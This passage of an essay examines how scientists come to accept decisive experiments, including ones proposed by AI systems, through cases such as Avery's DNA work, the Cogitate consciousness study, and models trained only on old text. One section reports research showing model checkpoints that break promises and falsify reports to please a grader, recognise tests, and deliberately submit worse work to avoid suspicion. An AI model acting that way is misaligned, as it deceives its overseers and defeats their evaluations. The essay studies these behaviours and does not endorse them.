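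Mathematicians had to trust Lean's checking program, which people had tested for years on other proofs, rather than Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. They also had to make sure that the statement at the end of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Specialists could do this by reading the statement, which is short.

Nobody can do the same for the claim that a sample was pure. Everything that decides whether a proof is correct is in the file. What decides whether Avery's sample was pure was in the test tube, and a file can contain only measurements of it. Suppose somebody wrote out Avery's argument in Lean:

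1. If the sample contained more than 5 per cent protein, the colour test would have been positive.
2. The colour test was negative.
3. Therefore the sample contained at most 5 per cent protein.

Lean would confirm that the third line follows from the first two, but not that either is true. The first depends on how the test behaves with this kind of protein, and the second on whether somebody did the test properly. Chemists would need further experiments to support these claims, and those experiments would have assumptions of their own. Even if every line were true, Mirsky could still say that 2 per cent of protein was enough.

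A formal proof is also easier to copy than a laboratory sample. Anyone can download the same 17 million lines and run the same check, but a laboratory that wants to check a sample usually has to make a new one. If the result differs, the two laboratories may disagree about which of them made a mistake. The experimenter's regress starts with that disagreement and has no equivalent in a formal proof.

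Krenn's detector designs lie in between. Physicists can use independent software to confirm that a design should work, but the software makes assumptions about mirrors and lasers that only a real detector could test. A second AI system could review the physics, but Abram warns that it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Checking that a result is correct doesn't show whether it matters. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that some experts would call AI findings groundbreaking while others dismissed them as obvious or unimportant. Nobody could dismiss an answer to the Riemann hypothesis that way, because mathematicians have wanted one for more than a century. An AI system's proposal for settling a dispute scientists already care about would have the same advantage.

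### Prediction without understanding

Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They think scientists would still want to know how it makes these predictions. They also ask whether people can safely validate an AI system's ideas that they cannot understand.

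They borrow an account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand something if they have a theory whose consequences they can recognise in outline without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who understands why gases expand when heated can say what will happen to a sealed tin in a fire without working out the pressure. Physicists could do the exact calculations for the new gravitational-wave detectors but, without them, could not say in outline how the detectors would behave.

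There is a good case that accurate prediction is enough, even without an explanation. Physicists accepted that parity fails without knowing why, and they have used quantum mechanics for a century without agreeing on what it means. If an oracle had been right about ten thousand surprising experiments, it would be foolish to ignore its next prediction just because nobody could follow its reasoning.

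The trouble is that a method can predict well for reasons that stop applying. In the eighteenth century astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the sun, measured in units of the earth's distance, roughly fit the formula

0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth and so on. Nobody knew why. The formula gave 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and Uranus, discovered in 1781, turned out to be at 19.2. It also left a gap at 2.8, where astronomers found the asteroid Ceres in 1801. Then they found Neptune at 30.1, where the formula gave 38.8. Two impressive successes had told them very little about the third case, and without a theory behind the formula they had no way of knowing where it would fail.

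Scientists can understand a theory well and still get wrong predictions from it, as astronomers did when they applied Newton's theory to Mercury's orbit. But their understanding let them calculate the error precisely and identify which assumptions might be to blame. If the wrong prediction had come from an oracle, they would have had only a number, with no assumptions to check.

How much people need to understand depends on what they want to do. To use a detector, they only need to know that it works, but to accept a crucial experiment, they need to know what each theory predicts and which auxiliary hypotheses those predictions rely on. They don't need to know how the AI system came up with the idea, just as chemists could accept Kekulé's ring structure for benzene without knowing about the daydream he said inspired it.

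Krenn and Champion suggest building a "Teacher AI" that would explain other systems' discoveries, answer questions and set exercises to test people's understanding. This could work well where a simple explanation exists, but there may not always be one, and a teacher that has to satisfy its students might give them a simple but false explanation.

### An AI system with a stake in the answer

An AI system that proposes a test of yeast genes is unaffected by the result, but one that proposes experiments on whether AI systems are safe may be affected, since the result could decide whether people deploy it, retrain it or give it more freedom. This is a problem if its training has made its behaviour depend on what people will reward, whether or not it has feelings about the result.

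Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this dependence. Developers train models partly by having an automated grader score their answers. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of one and cannot distinguish them.

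The researchers needed a situation in which the two theories predict different behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of writing loops in computer code and users preferred the ordinary way, and in the other's the preferences were reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the work, defines the

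grader gap = rate of compact loops in the first copy − rate in the second.

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The test is a small-scale crucial experiment. Its main auxiliary hypothesis is that the documents change what the model believes about the grader and little else. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party, and the method mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

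They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
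| Early version | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late version | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The gap also widened in a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

This is good evidence that training can produce a model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes, but it doesn't show that released models bias their scientific proposals. The versions tested had no safety training, o3 is an old model, and nobody asked it to propose an experiment. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen if developers trained a model on scientists' ratings of its proposals. The model might learn to suggest what its judges like, and Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer hypotheses that seem probable and resemble their own. A proposal to test something everyone believes would then be unlikely to earn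 a high rating.

Researchers who experiment on AI systems also have to assume that the subject will not behave differently because it recognises the test, an assumption physicists don't have to make about cobalt. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. They also cite an Anthropic report on a model that had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If the subject or a closely related model also designed the experiment, the subject might be even better at recognising the test.

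It would still be a mistake to reject every AI safety proposal that comes from an AI system. Suppose a system proposes an experiment on itself, and people can work out independently that one likely result would show it to be unsafe. The system's stake in the answer is a reason to have someone else run the experiment and analyse the data, but not a reason to reject the experiment. People should be much more suspicious of a proposed test that a safe system and an unsafe one would both pass.

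## What would help a community recognise a correct decisive experiment sooner?

Scientists usually argue about what a result means after they have seen it, when each side knows which interpretation suits its theory. In an adversarial collaboration, a term coined by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, supporters of rival theories design a study together and state their predictions before running it. The largest so far tests theories of consciousness.

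### The Cogitate study

Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes how Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 consciousness experiments and could largely predict which theory each would support from its design alone. In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation held a workshop in Seattle to design fairer tests, which led to the Cogitate Consortium.

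The consortium tested two theories of consciousness. According to Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is essential to this. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. The theory's supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

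In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of the theories helped write the predictions and the criteria for meeting them, but neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

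| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | The front as well as the back | Mainly the back | The back revealed the kind of picture and which way it faced; the front revealed the kind but hardly the direction |
| Activity while a picture is showing | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Steady activity at the back throughout | Steady activity at some places at the back; at the front, a burst only when the picture appeared |
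| Areas working in step | Front and visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | No lasting link at the back; a brief link to the front, but not by the measure agreed beforehand |

The missing second burst was the worst result for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the predicted pair of bursts. The equipment probably didn't cause this, since the same region responded strongly when pictures appeared, and electrodes elsewhere did record pairs. The worst result for integrated information theory was the missing link at the back of the brain. Here the equipment is a more plausible explanation, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas concerned, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

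Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. He said "their IQ leaps 15 points" when they have an inconvenient result to explain. Tononi and two colleagues concluded that the results supported their theory overall, and blamed the sparse electrodes for the missing link. Dehaene suggested that the participants had stopped thinking about each picture before it disappeared, so there was no change in consciousness to detect. He also complained that nobody had tested the mathematical core of the rival theory. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen such replies. The study tested each theory together with a claim about where in the brain it operates. As Duhem would have expected, a theorist can give up the claim about location and keep the theory.

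Outsiders were also divided. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts signed a letter criticising the study and calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of them, Joel Snyder, said that other theories could have produced the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* makes a similar point and argues that the study exposed a weakness in the measurements more than in the theories.

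The study took 42 scientists seven years, and it narrowed the dispute without settling which theory is right. Both sides now have to explain why particular predictions they had signed failed, and some of their explanations can be tested. Dehaene proposed making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having an object slip behind a screen, to see whether the second burst then appears. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned follow-up in monkeys and mice, for which the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens when a picture disappears. This is less encouraging. The theory's supporters may have learned from the failure, or they may just have made the theory harder to refute.

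The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". This is a reasonable standard, because a community can accept a result even if its most committed opponents do not. The consortium has published data from the study, including the recordings described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so other people can check the analysis.

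Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict, partly because nobody had agreed how to add up passes and failures of different importance. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* comes from a collaboration that tried to fix this by choosing a Bayesian method for combining its results before it had them. This method works best if each side says how strongly it expects each result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory's supporters give the second burst a probability of 0.9 and its opponents give it 0.2. If no burst appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8 to 1 against the theory. Supporters who suspect that participants' minds will wander can lower their figure to 0.6, which reduces the ratio to 2 to 1. But they have to lower it before the experiment, and they get less credit if the burst does appear.

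### A bet about AI risk

A contributor to an online forum has suggested using the same method for disagreements about the dangers of AI. Two experts, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks such fears are misplaced, would look for an experiment whose result they predict differently. They would agree in advance that the loser would concede a public bet, and a mixed team would run the experiment. The aim is to stop both from claiming afterwards that they had expected the result. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that many experts remember giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually gave.

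Finding the experiment is difficult. Two experts may expect the same behaviour from every existing AI system and disagree only about much more capable ones, so no experiment on present systems would have a likelihood ratio far from one. Conceding a bet may also change little. In 2023 the neuroscientist Christof Koch publicly conceded a 25-year-old bet that researchers would by then have found the brain activity that goes with consciousness. He continued to support integrated information theory and defended it with Tononi and other colleagues. Even so, a failed search for an experiment would be useful if it showed that the two experts disagree about the future and not about any present evidence.

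### Testing the assumptions first

Dehaene's reply about wandering minds challenged the auxiliary hypothesis that people stay conscious of a picture for as long as it is in front of them. The consortium had partly checked this in a separate experiment, where a surprise memory test confirmed that participants had been aware of the pictures but did not show for how long. Writing the assumption down in full beforehand might have made this gap obvious.

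An AI system that proposes an experiment could therefore also list every assumption a critic might blame for the result, with an inexpensive test of each. For Avery's 1944 experiment, the list might have looked like this.

| What a critic could say | Test | When it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of protein did the work | Destroy the DNA with a purified enzyme and see whether the activity stops | By 1944; German chemists had published a purification in 1941 |
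| The substance only triggers capsule growth | Try to transfer another trait, such as drug resistance | By 1944; doctors already knew of pneumococci that resisted sulfa drugs |
| Bacteria have no genes | Cross two strains with different defects and look for offspring with neither | By about 1946, when Lederberg and Tatum did it |
| DNA is too uniform to carry information | Compare the proportions of its bases in different species | By the late 1940s, with new ways of separating and measuring small amounts |

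McCarty did not know of the German paper. Nobody reported transferring drug resistance until 1951, although the bacteria needed to try it had existed for years. An AI system that has read widely could help with both problems by finding methods that the experimenters have missed and pointing out tests that nobody has tried.

The earlier example of the sceptic shows how much such tests can achieve. With a prior probability of 0.1 for DNA, and a 0.3 chance that protein would have produced the same results, the sceptic ended up at 0.25. If the enzyme test lowers that 0.3 to 0.05, the probability becomes

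(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67.

If the tests on bacterial genes and on the bases also raise the prior to 0.5, the posterior becomes 0.95. All these numbers are invented, but they show how a sceptic could be persuaded without anyone repeating the main experiment.

The table contains only the objections that turned out to matter, whereas a real list from 1944 might have had fifty items. The assumptions to test first are those that are fairly likely to be false and that, if false, would still have produced the same result. The critics should also say in advance what would satisfy them. If somebody had asked Mirsky in 1946 how little protein would be too little to matter, he would have found it harder to argue in 1950 that any amount might be enough.

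A list of assumptions can also create false confidence. The AI system may leave out the one that is false, either because it failed to identify it or because its training rewarded getting proposals accepted. Critics should therefore write their own lists before they read the system's.

### A second experiment with different weaknesses

The proposal could include a second experiment that would fail for different reasons, since agreement between unlike methods did much to persuade people in the historical cases. Suppose the new theory makes a positive result certain, and each experiment has a 5 per cent chance of giving a false positive if the theory is wrong. If these errors are independent, both experiments will give false positives 0.25 per cent of the time, so two positive results have a likelihood ratio of 400. But if there is a 2 per cent chance of a shared fault that makes both give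 false positives, the ratio cannot be higher than 50, however good the experiments are otherwise.

The Cogitate study had this problem even though it recorded brain activity in three ways. Scanners that track blood flow show where activity is but are slow. Magnetic sensors are fast but locate activity less precisely. Electrodes are both fast and precise, but they cover only the parts of the brain where surgeons put them. The three methods made up for one another's weaknesses, but every participant saw the same sort of pictures and did the same task. If people's minds wandered, all three methods would have missed the second burst of activity for the same reason.

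For DNA, a good second experiment would have been to measure how much of it cells contain. Evidence of this kind later persuaded Mazia. In 1948 André Boivin and Roger and Colette Vendrely reported that bull sperm have about half as much DNA as the animal's other cells, as expected of genetic material. This does not prove that genes are DNA, because anything attached to the chromosomes in a fixed proportion would follow the same pattern. But the measurement would not have shared the weaknesses of Avery's extracts and serum. The method was available in 1944, and an AI system could have proposed it together with the main experiment.

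A funder may be unable to pay for two experiments at a billion dollars each. It would then make sense to run a cheaper one first, even if it is less decisive. A negative result might save the cost of the more expensive one, and a positive result would make it easier to justify.

### Records of what the agents did

People who want to check an AI system's experiment need to know what it did, including what it tried and left out. Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that when AI agents do the work, people cannot see what happened, say who is responsible or repeat it. Laboratories have managed with patchy records because they could question a colleague whose reputation was at stake, but they cannot rely on that with an agent that tries 10,000 settings overnight.

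Mo proposes that software should record everything as the work proceeds, including the exact model, its instructions and settings. The record should link each conclusion to the data behind it, so that a change in the data flags every conclusion that depends on it. A named person should be responsible for each part of the work. Computers would do routine checks, people would inspect random samples, and important claims would get a full review.

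There is some evidence that records of how an experiment was done help in finding flaws. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two AI research systems an invented task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers before. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by looking at the final test scores, which makes results look better than they are. The team then used a language model to look for such flaws. It was right 51 per cent of the time when it read only the finished papers, about the same as chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it had the logs and code.

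That is a large improvement, but the checker was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and both research systems are now old. Machine-learning research is also an easy case, because the whole experiment runs on a computer. A log from a biology laboratory can show that a robot received the command to add an enzyme, but not that the enzyme was still active.

Mo admits that complete records would be expensive, could expose private data and might put small laboratories at a disadvantage. Scientists may also be less willing to try odd ideas if strangers will read every failed attempt. The records would be too long for people to read in full, so other AI systems would have to do much of the checking, and those systems would need checking too. A funder could limit the burden by requiring complete records only for claims that many people intend to build on.

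Records also make it easier to repeat an experiment. If a robot did the work, another laboratory can run the same instructions on its own machines within days. This would catch a contaminated sample or a loose cable, but not a mistake in the design, which the second robot would repeat. A better but slower check is for an outside group to write its own procedure from the stated hypothesis. Repeating experiments also protects against accepting wrong results. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 published psychology experiments, and only 36 per cent of the repeats gave a statistically significant result.

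### Money for improbable proposals

These measures help only if someone funds the experiment, and reviewers seem to mark down unusual ideas. In "Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier" (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 reviewers and found that the most novel proposals got lower scores. The lower scores could reflect sound judgment, since most highly novel ideas probably fail, but the study did not follow the proposals to find out.

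Several funders have tried other rules. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and the council draws the winners at random from those that pass. From 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany combined a similar draw with its jury's choices. In Denmark, the Villum Foundation hides applicants' names in one of its programmes and lets each reviewer back one proposal against the judgment of the others. That last rule suits an experiment that one specialist thinks promising and everyone else thinks hopeless, since its average score would be too low to win funding. Hiding the names would also hide whether an AI system wrote the proposal.

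Scientists seem willing to accept lotteries. In a 2020 survey of 126 people who had applied for the New Zealand grants, 63 per cent found the lottery acceptable and 25 per cent did not, though support was higher among those who had won. Showing that such rules lead to more discoveries is much harder. If one improbable proposal in a thousand succeeds and a funder backs 50 a year, it should expect one success every twenty years. A trial comparing two funding rules could therefore run for decades without a clear answer.

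The best evidence is indirect. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1 per cent, but also more flops. Because the institute had picked them for their promise and funded them generously, tolerance of failure may not fully explain the difference.

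AI creates a new problem for lotteries, because anyone with a capable model can enter 10,000 proposals and win most of the draws. A funder would have to limit entries per applicant, but that would only move the screening problem to the applicants, although they may know more about their own proposals than a panel does. Reserving money also works only when each test is fairly cheap. A funder that sets aside 5 per cent of a billion-dollar budget can pay for 50 experiments at a million dollars each, but can't pay for one that costs a hundred million.

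### Models that do not know the answer

It would help to know which of these remedies would have worked in the past. People cannot test this on themselves, because they already know that genes are made of DNA. Researchers could instead train a language model only on text from before 1944, which doesn't include that finding. They could then ask the model which experiment to run next, or have it rank Avery's experiment among a hundred others.

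They could also show the model evidence in different orders, which nobody can do with the biologists of the 1940s. Bayes' theorem gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence comes in, because multiplying by 3 and then by 9 is the same as multiplying by 9 and then by 3. If one copy of the model reads Avery's paper before Chargaff's, another reads Chargaff's first, and they end up with different opinions, the order has affected the model's judgment.

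By late 2026 several groups have built models of this general kind.

| Model | Text used for training | Parameters (adjustable numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1800 to 1875 | 1.2 billion |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion |
| Ranke-4B, a family of models | Cut-offs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion |

The main danger is that later knowledge leaks into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, reports that Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936, six years after its cut-off. TimeCapsule, a model trained on Victorian texts (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, *TimeCapsule*, 2026), sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but it shows that modern additions to old books can reach the model. A librarian's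 note saying that Avery discovered what genes are made of would ruin a test on DNA.

Knowledge can also leak in after the main training, when developers teach a model to answer questions, usually with examples written by modern people or modern AI systems. The TypewriterLM team therefore built its example answers from documents written before 1914, and allowed only words from the document plus a short list of common ones such as "the". To check the cut-off, the team measured how well the model predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Its predictions got worse for events after 1913, while those of an ordinary modern model stayed about equally accurate. This is good evidence that the model lacks general knowledge of modern history, but it could still have learned one crucial fact.

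A simpler method is to tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) studies instructions that also require the model to give the date when each fact it uses became public. But Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. A modern model playing a biologist of 1943 could cite only papers from before 1943 and still favour DNA because its training data includes the later finding that genes are made of it.

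The person asking the question can also give away the answer. Someone who asks a model with a 1943 training cut-off how to test whether genes are made of DNA has already supplied the hardest part, which is the idea that they might be. The question would have to be broader. Researchers should also ask similar questions about claims that turned out to be false, such as N-rays, using a model with a cut-off before 1904. Otherwise, a model that endorses every surprising idea would appear to have excellent judgement.

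These models are still too weak for a fair test. On a set of school science questions with about four choices each, Talkie gets 56 per cent right and TypewriterLM 43 per cent, while a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size gets 77 per cent. If Talkie failed to propose a crucial experiment, we would learn little about what a stronger system could have done. Old text is also scarce, and much of what was published after 1930 is still under copyright, which makes the DNA case harder to study than earlier ones.

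Cholera in Victorian London might be a better place to start. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of William Farr, who found that deaths from cholera fell with height above the Thames. He blamed bad air collecting in low places, but dirty river water would have produced the same pattern. In 1854 the physician John Snow found a way to separate the two explanations. Two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets, where everyone breathed the same air, but only one took its water from the polluted part of the river. Its customers suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, against 37 for the other company, which had moved its intake to a cleaner stretch only in 1852. A model whose training text stopped at the end of 1852 could have learned about the move, Farr's theory and Snow's suggestion, first published in 1849, that dirty water spreads cholera. Researchers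 could then see whether it proposed the comparison. TimeCapsule would be unsuitable because its training text runs to 1875, well after Snow made the comparison.

Djajadikerta also suggests running populations of AI agents under different rules, for example in small isolated teams or large connected ones, to see which make more discoveries. Researchers could use the same set-up to compare ways of judging results. They would give the agents a simulated world with hidden laws, have only some groups agree on their predictions in advance, and count how often each group rejected a true law or accepted a false one. Unlike historians, they would know the right answer in every case, even when all the agents got it wrong. But agents that share one underlying model may agree with each other far more readily than scientists do, and they have no careers to protect, so a rule that works for them would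 still need to be tested with people.
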